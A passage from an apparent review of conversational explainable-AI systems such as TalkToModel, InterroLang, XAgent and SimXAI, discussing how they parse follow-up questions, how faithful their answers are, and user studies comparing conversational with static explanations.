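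*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand et al., 2023) reviewed 48 studies in which people used interactive explanations. It sorted the techniques into selective ones, which help users choose what to look at, mutable ones, which let users change something and see the result, and dialogic ones, which involve an exchange with the system. Across the studies, interactive explanations seemed more useful to users and improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they took longer. Results conflicted on whether they increased mental effort and overconfidence. Few of the studies measured learning or curiosity. Because the review covers sliders and filters as well as dialogue, its findings may not hold for conversation alone.

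People may also not realize that they need help. Xuan and colleagues asked nine interviewees for information that an explanation did not contain. The interviewees often made up an answer without noticing, and access to a conversational system did not reliably correct them. Asking them what they wanted from an explanation would not have revealed this problem.

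## How a system turns a question into an answer

A conversational system answers questions about a model by turning the user's words into a calculation and then turning the result back into words. Follow-up questions are the hardest because people leave out whatever they think is obvious from the conversation.

Suppose the credit applicant asks, "What would my score be with eight accounts?", and the system replies that it would fall from 31 to 28. The applicant then types, "And what if it were lower?" The second question leaves out whose score to compute. "It" probably means the number of accounts but could mean the score, and "lower" gives a direction without a number. A bank employee would know from the conversation which applicant and which input the question was about, but would still have to ask how many accounts.

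### TalkToModel: translating the question into a command

TalkToModel (2022–2023), which Slack and colleagues tested with healthcare workers and students, uses a language model to translate the user's question into a command. An engine runs the command, and a template puts the result into words.

Every command has to follow a grammar, a set of rules about which operations exist, what information each one needs and how they fit together. In a simplified notation, the command for the question about eight accounts would be:

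`predict(change(filter(data, id, 12), accounts, 8, set))`

Read from the inside out, this means finding record 12 (our applicant), setting the number of accounts to 8, and running the model. The grammar can also express more complicated requests, such as how the number of accounts would have to change for an approval. To answer that, TalkToModel generates 100 counterfactual explanations and summarises how they change that number. Slack and colleagues found that the grammar could express 30 of 31 core questions from the question bank.

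The language model learns to write commands from examples. Slack and colleagues wrote 687 templates, each pairing a type of question with the matching command. The system fills in the names and values from a new dataset, which usually produces 20,000 to 40,000 training pairs. When the trained model writes a command, the system blocks every word that the grammar does not allow at that point, a technique called guided decoding. This ensures that the engine can run the command, even if it isn't what the user meant.

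Two operators carry context from one turn to the next. `previous_filter` retrieves the last selection of cases, and `previous_operation` retrieves the last thing the system did with them. If a user asks about people over 30 and then asks, "What do you predict for them?", `previous_filter` supplies the people over 30.

If the applicant asks "And what if it were lower?", `previous_filter` would correctly supply record 12. But `change` also needs an input and a number, and for numerical inputs the grammar accepts only numbers that appear in the user's current message. This message contains none, so no valid command can express the question. Guided decoding still produces some valid command, so the applicant would probably get the answer to a different question.

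Including a number in the question does not always help. *SimXAI* documents a conversation with TalkToModel about a diabetes model in which the user asked what would happen if glucose was 50, and then, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel kept glucose at 50, set the body mass index to 105, and changed its answer from no diabetes to diabetes. Neither operator identifies the last input the user mentioned, so the language model had to choose an input and chose the wrong one. The reply stated both values, so an attentive user could have noticed the mistake.

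The system puts the engine's result into a template, a ready-made sentence with gaps for the names and numbers. Slack and colleagues chose templates because a language model writing freely might invent something. The replies are less natural, but they match what the engine computed.

### InterroLang and XAgent: recognising the question

*INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted TalkToModel to models that classify text, keeping most of the design but replacing the translation step. Its preferred version uses one small model to recognise the type of request and another to pick out details such as a record number, rather than writing a whole command. The system takes "it" or "this" to mean the last record mentioned. That works for "Show me a counterfactual for this", but in our applicant's follow-up the system would take "it" to mean the applicant instead of the accounts.

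InterroLang can also ask for clarification. If several types of request seem likely, it asks which one the user meant. If it recognises the request but lacks a necessary detail, such as which record to explain, it asks for that detail.

*XAgent* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) describes a system that compares the user's message with a collection of paraphrased questions based on the question bank. If no match is good enough, it shows the five most similar questions and lets the user pick one, see more or rephrase. Their previous version stopped when it found no good match. XAgent also has a "missing data" state, in which it keeps asking until it has the information it needs. For example, when a user asks how "this feature" affects the prediction, it asks for the feature's name.

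XAgent would probably recognise the applicant's follow-up as a "what if" question and ask which input to change and to what number. Asking is slower than keeping track of the accounts, but safer than guessing. *SimXAI* shows that XAgent can also fail to interpret very short messages, such as a bare "Why?" straight after a prediction.

### SimXAI: letting a language model call functions

*SimXAI*, from October 2026, replaces the command translator, the context rules and the templates with a single language model that can call functions, an approach known as tool calling. The developer briefly describes what each function does, what information (arguments) it needs and what it returns. The language model reads these descriptions and writes a call, then other software runs the function and returns the result to the model.

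SimXAI has 11 functions. One returns the prediction for a case, nine match the nine types of question in the question bank, and one describes the model, including its training, strengths and limitations.

The system handles each message as follows:

1. Decide whether the message needs a function. If it doesn't, answer from the language model's own knowledge and the conversation so far, and stop.
2. Choose a function.
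3. Take the arguments from the message and the conversation.
4. If a required argument is missing, search the earlier conversation for it. If it isn't there, ask the user. Repeat until nothing is missing.
5. Run the function.
6. Write a reply based on its output.

For "And what if it were lower?", the language model should choose the "what if" function. It can use the earlier conversation to identify the applicant and to work out that "it" means the number of accounts. The applicant hasn't given a new number, so the system should ask for one. If the applicant replies "four", the function runs the credit model with four accounts and returns 39. The language model can then write, "With four accounts, your score would be 39, which is 8 points more than now."

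But the clarification step might not work this way, because the "what if" function takes only one argument, the complete case to run through the model. If the language model fills in six accounts itself, the case is complete and no argument is missing. The applicant would then get a correct answer about six accounts, a number they never specified. The published tests do not measure how often SimXAI asks for clarification when it should.

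A system can make such guesses visible. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, built to explain forecasts of energy consumption. It also calls functions, but it has to state what it is about to do. In the credit example, it might write, "I will compute your score with six accounts", and the applicant could object.

Tool calling also makes it easier to move to a new model or dataset. TalkToModel needs a new grammar and a newly trained translator for each dataset. With SimXAI, the function descriptions stay the same, and the developer only has to connect them to the new model's explanation methods. However, tool calling works only if the language model makes several correct decisions in a row.

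### How often the systems choose the right function

*SimXAI* tested function choice, called parsing, at three levels: single questions, short conversations in which words like "it" referred back to an earlier message, and longer dialogues of 12 to 24 turns. It also checked whether replies kept to the information in a function's output, which is called response-to-tool faithfulness.

| Test | Size | Correct |
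|---|---|---|
| Function choice, single questions | 462 questions | 86% |
| Function choice, short conversations | 26 questions in 10 conversations | 88% |
| Function choice, dialogues about a sentiment model | 40 questions in 4 dialogues | 92.5% |
| Function choice, dialogues about a heart rate model | 31 questions in 4 dialogues | 96% |
| Response-to-tool faithfulness, sentiment model | 71 questions for both models together | 93.6% |
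| Response-to-tool faithfulness, heart rate model | (as above) | 91.5% |

Only the test of single questions is large. In the sentiment dialogues, three more mistakes would have lowered the result from 92.5% to 85%. GPT-5.1 wrote the long dialogues, in some cases after reading the descriptions of the 11 functions, so its invented users' requests may match the functions more closely than real users' requests would. Five members of the research group rated the dialogues' realism at 3.75 out of 5 on average.

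*SimXAI* suggests that accuracy was higher in the dialogues because the context made the user's intention clearer. This is possible, but the questions in the dialogues also differed from those in the single-question test. Part of that test came from *CoXQL* (2024), a dataset with 31 types of request. Language models had trouble with the requests in that dataset that need several pieces of information.

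The reported accuracy measures only whether SimXAI chose the right function. If it had answered our applicant's follow-up by calling the "what if" function with a lower income, that would still have counted as correct. The tests of TalkToModel were stricter, because the whole command had to match, including names and numbers. Slack and colleagues had crowd workers rephrase 50 questions per dataset and kept between 146 and 201 of the rephrasings for each. Their best translator got 76.8% right for diabetes, 66.4% for reoffending and 63.5% for credit. Accuracy fell to between 24% and 51% when a command combined operations in a way that wasn't in the training data.

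Later work often cites only the 76.8%. Krjutškov and colleagues compare it with up to 94% for the Explainability Assistant, whose test also required the right arguments. But the 94% comes from a different test, with 100 questions about energy consumption. The researchers wrote 20 of the questions and checked the other 80, which language models generated. A tool-calling design alone does not guarantee high accuracy, since the result also depended heavily on the language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 93% to 94%, and GPT-5-mini only 74% to 79%.

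InterroLang has the advantage of having been tested on questions that people typed while using it. Its small models got 79% to 84% of these right, compared with 67% to 73% for a general language model about 25 times as large. All the models had to recognise InterroLang's own set of operations, so these figures aren't directly comparable with SimXAI's either.

Small error rates add up over a conversation. Suppose a system chooses the right function 92.5% of the time and words the output faithfully 93.6% of the time, as SimXAI did for the sentiment model. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 87% of answers will be free of both, and a conversation with ten questions will contain at least one error about three times in four. Some of these errors will be obvious and easy to correct, but others, such as answering about the wrong input, can look just like good answers.

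### A trial with 30 users

A user study in *SimXAI* tested whether the new design made a practical difference. Thirty lay participants used TalkToModel twice, in random order, once with its original conversational layer and once with SimXAI in its place. Both versions used the same diabetes model and explanation methods. With each version, participants answered up to nine multiple-choice questions, such as which input mattered most for a patient's prediction.

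| Measure | Original TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct answers, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Turns per conversation | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Minutes per conversation | 7.4 | 5.8 |

Both differences in accuracy were highly significant. Participants also rated SimXAI better at keeping track of the conversation (4.37 against 3.13 out of 5), and 24 of the 30 preferred it overall. They gave up on 24 questions with each version, so most of the gain in accuracy came from replacing wrong answers with right ones. Many users of the original version therefore stopped asking after accepting a wrong answer.

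The study is good evidence that the conversational layer affects what people get out of the same explanation methods, but weaker evidence for tool calling. SimXAI's language model has 8 billion parameters and was trained specifically to call functions, while TalkToModel relied on older and smaller models, so the study can't separate the benefit of the design from that of a better language model. Some of the questions also required follow-ups that TalkToModel handles badly, such as "What would be the prediction if it is decreased?" with a new value. Participants using the original version also did much worse than those in Slack and colleagues' own study, where healthcare workers were right on 92% of the questions they answered, so the size of the gap may depend on the participants and the questions.

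The study also tested whether people could find information, not whether they understood the model. Participants could read most answers directly from the system's replies. They did not have to predict the model's output for new patients without help, as they would in a simulation task.

### When the wording contradicts the output

A language model that writes its own sentences can misstate a function's output, which templates rarely do. For *SimXAI*'s faithfulness test, the researchers wrote the correct function output for each question by hand, so they could judge the wording separately from the choice of function. Between 6% and 9% of replies failed. A language model acting as judge agreed with the human ratings about 90% of the time, which *SimXAI* describes as promising. But a judge that approved every reply would have agreed with the humans more than 91% of the time, so the agreement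 rate doesn't show that an automatic judge can find the bad replies.

The errors can be serious. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a language model the four most important inputs for a credit decision, with a sign showing whether each raised or lowered the risk. They instructed it to name at least three inputs, describe how these changed the risk, and avoid jargon and numbers. In one case they examined closely, the model reversed the direction of three of the four inputs. Our applicant might similarly read that late payments had raised the score. Pratama and Tseng conclude that careful instructions are not enough and that systems have to check the text after it is generated. They document only one such case, and their language model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters, so we can infer little from this about how often a current model would make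 the same mistake.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models turn SHAP attributions into text for 100 people from each of four datasets on credit, education and employment. Certain input values led the language models to write plausible but false statements. Some of these values were more common in one social group than in another, so the explanations were more accurate for some groups than for others. Using a more faithful language model removed this difference.

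*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes one way to check the text. A language model extracts each input's rank, its sign and, if given, its value from the finished explanation. The system compares these with the original SHAP table and reports any mismatch, and another component turns the report into instructions for a correction. In the credit example, the explanation should rank late payments first, with a minus sign. The check catches reversed signs and swapped ranks if the language model extracts them correctly. It would not catch an invented reason why the bank's model penalises late payments, because the table contains no reasons.

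### Faithful wording of an unfaithful explanation

Even a reply that matches the function's output can be wrong about the model. The function may run LIME, which approximates the model with a weighted sum. If the approximation is poor, the language model will accurately report a poor explanation. *SimXAI* states that its tests cover only the conversational layer, not the explanation methods behind it.

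Different methods can also disagree about the same model. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ranked them quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A system that used SHAP might therefore give a different main reason for a rejection than one that used LIME, and both could pass a test of response-to-tool faithfulness.

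TalkToModel tries to deal with this by comparing several explanations and showing the best. For each case it runs SHAP and four versions of LIME. It then adds small random changes to the inputs that each method ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

Fudge(S) = average of |f(x) − f(x with random changes to the inputs in S)|

Faithfulness = Fudge(top 1) + Fudge(top 2) + … + Fudge(top K)

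Here f(x) is the model's prediction for the case, S is a set of inputs, and K is half the number of inputs. Each average covers 10,000 random changes. If a method has found the inputs that matter, changing them should change the prediction a lot. TalkToModel picks the method with the highest total, or the more stable explanation if the totals are nearly tied. In tests on three datasets, the explanations it selected identified important inputs better than SHAP or any single version of LIME.

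This makes a bad ranking less likely, but the best of five explanations may still not be good. The measure also ignores whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. It ranks inputs by the size of their contributions and counts only the size of the change, so reversing every plus and minus in the list would not alter the total. For our applicant, an explanation in which seven accounts raised the score by 8 points would get the same total as the correct one.

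The choice of function can also cause a problem. If a system answers "Should I open more accounts?" with a feature attribution, the attribution and its wording may both be faithful, but the question is outside the explanation's scope.

### When the language model answers without a tool

In SimXAI's first step, the language model can answer from its own knowledge, which is reasonable for "Thank you" or "What does SHAP mean?" XAgent does the same with questions about terminology. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may make things up, but prefer an inaccurate answer to none because it keeps the conversation going. Users can at least check a definition elsewhere.

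A language model can give bad advice when it answers a question about the bank's model without running it. Suppose the applicant asks whether closing accounts would help, and the language model replies, without using a tool, that lenders generally prefer people with fewer accounts. This may be true of lenders, but in this bank's model the applicant's score peaks at four accounts, so going down to two would result in a lower score than stopping at four. Because the language model never ran the bank's model, there is no output to check the reply against, and response-to-tool faithfulness can't be measured.

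Users may not notice the difference, or may prefer the answer that has less to do with the model. InterroLang can show a feature attribution for a text, but it can also show a reason that a separate language model has written to justify the predicted label. Ten students who rated single replies from the system found 63% of the written reasons helpful, compared with 42% of the attributions, and also rated the written reasons correct slightly more often. The written reasons may well have been easier to read, but nothing ensured that they described what the classifier had done. *SimXAI* makes a similar objection to ECHO, an earlier tool-calling system whose language model can try again until the user is satisfied, even though a plausible answer will often satisfy a user whether or not it is correct.

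*Towards a Deeper Understanding* (Feustel, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a system deliberately adds general knowledge to its explanations. The system explained a credit model and a diabetes model to 80 people. After a feature attribution, it could offer prepared arguments about why an input matters to lenders or doctors. None of these arguments came from the model. For half of the participants, the researchers had trained the models on reversed labels, which made the predictions systematically wrong.

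In the credit task with the wrong model, people who asked for general knowledge agreed with the model's decisions more (4.15 out of 5) than people who didn't (3.30). This was the only difference in agreement or perceived plausibility that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 13 people in that condition asked for general knowledge, and they may have been more inclined to agree from the start. Still, the result fits the researchers' worry that sensible arguments about lending can make a wrong model seem plausible.

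General knowledge also took the place of information about the model. Counterfactual explanations appeared in 36% of conversations when general knowledge was available and 71% when it wasn't. This was partly because the system gave general arguments first and gave counterfactuals only when it had no arguments to offer.

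## Keeping answers short and inviting the next question

The conversations with Feustel and colleagues' system suggest that what a system explains first affects what users find out, because they can leave at any point. A designer has to decide how much to put in the first answer and how to tell users what else they can ask.

### The size of the first answer

The invented credit model has only four inputs, so a short answer to "Why 31?" can also be complete. A commercial model might have forty inputs. Naming only the two or three with the largest effects keeps the answer short, but the numbers may not add up. In the invented model, an applicant who hears only about late payments and accounts would subtract 20 from the reference score of 46, get 26 instead of 31, and wonder where the other 5 points came from. The system can avoid this by giving the remainder as one figure ("everything else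 added 5 points").

Leaving out small contributions can also hide useful information. A short answer would omit credit history because its contribution is zero, and an applicant who never sees it mentioned has little reason to ask whether it changes the advice about accounts.

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, compared two amounts of explanation for the same model. Their E-meter rated how positive a piece of writing was, using a weight for each of 600 words. One version showed only the overall rating on a gauge, while the other also coloured each word by its weight. Before trying either version, 74 people expected the one with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. After writing at least 100 words with each, 37 preferred the coloured words and 37 preferred the gauge alone.

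Thirteen participants called the colours distracting, although scores on a workload questionnaire did not differ between the versions. Nearly a quarter of those who chose the gauge wrongly believed that it took the context of their writing into account, when in fact both versions ran the same model. The colours also exposed mistakes, and one person came to dislike them because the E-meter had marked "isolated", the word for their most negative thought, as unimportant.

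The shorter explanation appealed to users partly because it hid the model's simplicity and errors. Springer and Whittaker suggest that this may help users at first, while they are forming a rough idea of how a system works. Hiding errors may be harmless in a mood meter, but an applicant who wants to contest a credit decision needs to see them.

In a second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students. One wanted colours only on the "big emotionally heavy words". Others assumed the rating was the ratio of positive to negative words, and one of them later worked out that "upset" had outweighed several mildly positive words. Springer and Whittaker conclude that an explanation should cover as much of the result as possible with as few inputs as possible. If we ignore plus and minus signs, our applicant's contributions total 25 points, and the two largest cover 20.

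Recent studies of chatbot logs suggest that word count alone is a poor guide to how much to say. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students showed the least understanding and the most renewed confusion after the longest replies, though students who were already more confused may have received longer replies. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after controlling for length. In the finance conversations analysed in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), longer replies were associated with more requests for clarification only when they were dense with information.

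These findings support cutting minor inputs from an answer before cutting the sentence that makes a number usable. An applicant could read "Seven accounts: −8" as meaning that seven is too few. Adding "Your score would be higher with fewer accounts, down to four" prevents that misreading, but the system would have to compute the ICE curve first.

There is little direct evidence on whether explanations of models should start short. Springer and Whittaker compared showing all the words with showing none, and did not test understanding. There still seems to be no experiment that varies only the number of inputs in the first answer and then tests how well people predict the model's output for new cases.

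### Progressive disclosure

Progressive disclosure means showing a little at first and more on request. Designers of early word processors and the Xerox Star office computer hid advanced controls so that beginners would make fewer mistakes. Springer and Whittaker proposed progressive disclosure for explanations after one interviewee clicked a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?", saw the coloured words, and tried to click the button again. The interviewee wanted "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does".

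In their proposal, each click on the button reveals another layer. For our applicant, the layers might be:

1. Your score is 31, and the bank approves applicants from 50.
2. The score depends on four facts about your finances.
3. Late payments lowered it by 12 points and the number of accounts by 8.
4. Income raised it by 5, and the length of your credit history made no difference compared with the reference applicant.
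5. The bank trained the model on these past cases, in this way.

This design suits people who want more but couldn't say what, since they only have to click a button. People who only want the score can stop at the first layer. But users can't choose what they see next. An applicant who wants to know about opening an account has no use for layers 4 and 5, and may leave after layer 3 with the wrong idea about the −8. Springer and Whittaker's own sketch for a medical model has the same problem, because it puts the tool for trying out changes last, after the most important inputs and a comparison with similar patients.

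Springer and Whittaker did not test the layered design. In a later article with four studies, they found that people were more likely to consult explanations while they were still learning how the system worked. If this also holds for credit models, applicants who have already settled on a wrong idea of how the model works will be less likely to press the button for an explanation.

### Menus, suggestions and free text

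A system can also let users choose the topic of the next answer, or choose it for them by asking a question.

| Design | In the credit example | Whom it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu of ready-made questions | The same list after every answer, including "What would bring me to 50?" | People who don't know what the system can answer | Some questions won't be on the list, and a long list takes time to read |
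| Suggested follow-ups | After the −8, a button with "What if I opened or closed an account?" | People who wouldn't have thought of the question | The designer or a language model steers the conversation |
| Free text | The applicant types "Should I open more accounts?" | People with a question of their own | Users must find the words, and the system may misread them |
| Questions from the system | "What do you think an eighth account would do to your score?" | People who wrongly believe they have understood | Users must make an effort and may have to put off their own question |

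How well a menu works depends on how well its designers anticipate what people want to know. A menu about one prediction, for example, would probably leave out the questions about basic concepts that Zhang and colleagues' participants asked. Free text lets users ask such questions, but Zhang and colleagues found that language models tended to give untruthful answers about basic machine learning concepts and explanation methods.

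Designers can improve a menu of questions by first collecting questions that people ask. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that did this for a model that predicts bike rentals. All 42 participants saw charts of how each input affected the predictions. One group also had a fixed set of written questions and answers, drawn partly from what people had asked in a pretest, and the other could type questions to an assistant. When later tested without help, the assistant group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly and the fixed-question group 47%, not a significant difference. Both groups made only modest use of the help they had. The researchers doubt that a much larger sample would change the result, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

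Suggested follow-up questions save users the work of thinking up their own. A participant in *Enhanced Self-Learning with Epistemologically-Informed LLM Dialogue* (2026), a study of a tool for independent learning, was glad not to have to "rack my brain". But participants could not fully understand why the tool suggested particular questions.

Many users ignore suggested questions, especially when they have to open them first. In *WaLLM*, Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) ran a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp and analysed 11 months of use by 96 people. A button under each reply opened two suggested questions, and a second button opened four more. People rarely used the suggestions, and when they did, they overwhelmingly picked one of the first two. Eltigani and colleagues contrast this with a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India, where most questions came from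 suggestions. That chatbot's narrower subject may have made the next question easier to guess, and the same would apply to explaining a single credit decision.

The order of suggestions therefore matters. If "How was the model trained?" comes first and "What if I opened or closed an account?" is hidden, few applicants will find the second question. Eltigani and colleagues also cite evidence that suggestion buttons can make people more likely to follow a chatbot's advice, so designers should be careful about suggesting "How do I close an account?" to someone who already has four accounts. Both chatbots answered general or medical questions, and neither study shows whether suggestions help people understand a predictive model.

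Free text gives users the most freedom, but they need extra turns to get a correct answer, and how many depends heavily on the software. In the *SimXAI* trial, people needed about half as many turns per correct answer with the newer language layer as with the older one. A menu avoids most of these extra turns because each question's meaning is set in advance.

People also need a reason to write a follow-up question. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that participants were more likely to write one if they disagreed with the system's answer. An applicant who has misread the −8 may see nothing to disagree with, and so may not ask.

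### The Intent Fulfilment Framework

Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more*, developed a method for deciding in advance which explanation should answer each question and what should come next. Their Intent Fulfilment Framework starts from five intents, or reasons for wanting an explanation:

- Transparency: how does the system reach its decisions?
- Actionability: what can I do about the result?
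- Effectiveness: how well does the system perform?
- Compliance: does it follow legal and ethical standards, such as fairness and data protection?
- Debugging: where are its defects and limits?

Each intent has a list of questions, and one or more types of explanation can answer each question. For example, a feature attribution answers "Why 31?", which falls under the transparency intent. A counterfactual explanation answers "What would bring me to 50?", which falls under actionability. If several types fit, the designers pick one as the recommended answer and turn the others into follow-ups.

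The framework has three kinds of follow-up. A complement makes the answer clearer or more complete, for example by adding a sentence on how to read the −8. A validation helps the user check the answer, perhaps with an attribution from a second method. A replacement gives a different type of explanation, such as a comparison with similar past applicants. All three serve the user's original intent, whereas a new question can introduce a different one.

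This lets the applicant say "I don't follow", "I don't believe you" or "That isn't what I wanted" without knowing the names of any methods. Validation is the weak point, because two attribution methods can disagree, as they did in Pratama and Tseng's credit model, or agree and both be wrong. A better check is available for a counterfactual explanation, which is to run the model on the changed record and see whether the score reaches 50.

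Wijekoon and colleagues tested the framework with a chatbot that explained loan decisions. Three researchers in explainable AI, who had applied for loans themselves, chose six questions covering three intents. Of the 54 participants, 25 could ask only these questions, and 29 also had follow-ups. All had at least an undergraduate degree.

The group with follow-ups gave more positive ratings on a six-question satisfaction scale and spent longer on the study (an average of 18 minutes, compared with 12½). In written comments, people without follow-ups more often complained that explanations were too technical or that they couldn't verify them. Several people with follow-ups praised the variety of explanations, and one liked having suggested questions when deciding what to do next.

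The comparison is weaker than it looks. Wijekoon and colleagues subtracted the number of people who gave each rating in one group from the number in the other. They did not adjust for the four extra people in the group with follow-ups, and they reported no significance tests. The group with follow-ups also automatically received written notes on every explanation, which several people in the other group said were missing. The notes alone might account for the difference.

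The researchers also noticed that 10 people in the group with follow-ups explored only two intents, compared with 2 in the other group, and concluded that these people's needs had been met. But those people may have been tired after a longer session. The study did not test whether anyone understood the loan model.

### When the system asks the questions

A system can take more of the initiative by asking users what they know and adjusting its explanations, which Rohlfing and colleagues describe as monitoring and scaffolding. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt could make a language model do this. Participants chatted with Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, about the board game Quarto, the human sleep cycle or the formation of black holes, rather than about a machine learning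 model.

For about half the participants, Llama was prompted only to act as an explainer. For the rest, the prompt also defined monitoring and scaffolding and included instructions to use them. Participants had up to 15 minutes to learn as much as they could, with a £1.50 bonus for active engagement. Afterwards they judged 14 statements about the topic as correct or incorrect (objective comprehension) and answered five multiple-choice questions that required applying what they had learned. Fichtel and colleagues analysed data from 277 of the 300 people who finished, excluding those who had not followed the instructions, for example by chatting about something else.

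| Measure | Plain prompt | Monitoring and scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences per reply | 17.8 | 12.0 |
| Messages per participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Length of conversation (minutes) | 12:26 | 13:25 |
| Rating for co-construction (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Self-rated comprehension afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Objective comprehension | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Applying the knowledge | 67.0% | 69.5% |

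The first four differences were significant and the other three were not. So the longer prompt made the conversations more interactive, and participants noticed, but they did not learn measurably more. Their sense of understanding rose by about the same amount with either prompt.

The increase in messages came mainly from conversations about sleep, where people sent 9.4 messages instead of 6.9, a significant rise. The rise for Quarto, from 9.3 to 10.5, was not significant, and the number for black holes fell slightly, from 8.6 to 8.1.

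The replies were also still long. Multiplying sentences by words per sentence gives roughly 300 words per reply with the plain prompt and 215 with the longer one, compared with about 20 for the first answer in our credit example. We can therefore learn little from the study about very short answers. We also can't separate the effect of length from the effect of Llama's questions, because the longer prompt changed both.

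Llama may not have adapted well enough to make a difference. In 14 conversations with the longer prompt, participants signalled that they hadn't understood. On average, the next explanations were easier to read for sleep and black holes, but a measure of text complexity rose by 38% for Quarto. With so few conversations, these averages are very uncertain.

Fichtel and colleagues also noticed more very high and very low comprehension scores with the longer prompt, and suggested that the prompt helped some people but not others. However, the standard deviation of the scores rose only from 15.6 to 16.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

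Excerpts from the conversations show problems with both prompts. After a long reply about black holes under the plain prompt, one participant wrote, "this is a lot can we take it bit by bit". Under the longer prompt, a participant learning Quarto had to set aside Llama's question about strategy to ask about the rules, writing, "I have another question, excuse me". A credit applicant who wants to know about opening an account might be just as impatient with a quiz about late payments.

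Users may not notice a question inside a long reply. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 11 people tried health chatbots, one of which gave long answers with questions sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the end. Participants tended to scan these answers, and some missed the questions or thought they were rhetorical. Yet when asked about length, participants tended to say they valued the longer answers. Users' stated preferences are therefore a poor guide to whether they will notice an invitation to continue.

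Asking users what they want carries a different risk, that the answer will fit their preferences but fail a requirement of the task. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each participant received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that fit the answer but couldn't be installed within the week the task allowed.

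People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. But they spent less time checking the recommendations, wrote fewer follow-up requests, and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Most participants had said they always or often checked details themselves when using AI.

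The recommendations in this group also reflected the answers, so their better fit may have mattered more than the questions. Either way, a credit system that starts by asking "Do you want to know the reasons or what to change?" might choose a more suitable explanation and also make the applicant less likely to question it.

Other questions may have the opposite effect. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which questions that prompted people to reason about an answer helped them spot flawed claims. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) found that users tended to ask more in their next turn after a chatbot asked a question that expressed curiosity, though users who were already interested may have led the chatbot to ask more such questions. The question about an eighth account is therefore more promising for our applicant than one about preferences.

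## Experiments comparing conversation with static explanations

Fichtel and colleagues' study couldn't show whether conversation works better than a static explanation, because all the participants had a conversation, whichever prompt Llama received. Few experiments have included a comparison group that had no conversation, and some of those tested only how well people could look up an answer.

### Reading a report or choosing questions

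Mindlin and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled of these experiments in April 2023, with 200 people recruited online in the UK and US. Their income model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. For each person in the data, participants could learn which attributes mattered most and least, how strongly each one influenced the prediction, what would have to change to switch the prediction, and what could change without switching it. They could also see the effect of changing a single attribute and how an attribute's values were spread across the dataset.

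The interactive group clicked on questions to get these answers in a chat window, while the static group read a report that listed all the answers in the same order as the questions. Nobody typed a question, so the software couldn't parse one incorrectly.

The experiment had three phases:

1. **Initial test.** Participants classified a set of people as earning more or less than $50,000, using only what they already knew.
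2. **Learning.** Participants guessed the outcome for another person, then saw the model's prediction and the explanations. Next they saw a slightly altered version of that person, with the changes highlighted, and had to predict the model's output again. They repeated this for several people.
3. **Final test.** Participants returned to the people from the initial test and predicted how the model would classify them, with no explanations to help.

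The people in the learning phase were altered versions of those in the two tests, so the final test covered cases similar to ones participants had already studied.

Some cases are harder to predict than others. To allow for this, the researchers scored participants with a one-parameter item response model, which estimates an ability for each participant and a difficulty for each case:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

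Someone whose ability equals a case's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right.

The groups did about equally well in the initial test, but the interactive group did significantly better in the final test (p = 0.004). The statistical test compares every member of one group with every member of the other. The interactive participant did better in about 65% of these pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. The published p-values are consistent with a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.008, which is still fairly strong evidence.

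However, the interactive group felt no surer of its final predictions and reported no greater understanding, so ratings alone would not have shown the benefit. The interactive group also did no better on the altered cases during the learning phase. Perhaps people who read the report could use an explanation while it was fresh but remembered less of it later.

The main weakness is that Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 participants, 54 from the static group and 53 from the interactive one. They dropped people who rushed, failed attention checks or didn't finish. They also dropped anyone who justified an answer in the final test with "Work Life Balance", a meaningless attribute they had added that the explanations always presented as the least important.

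Excluding people after they have seen the explanations can make two groups less comparable. If the researchers dropped bored members of the interactive group for clicking through quickly, the keener members remained, which exaggerated the benefit of interaction. But if more readers of the long report were dropped for missing the point about "Work Life Balance", the static group lost its weakest readers, and the true difference was larger than the published one.

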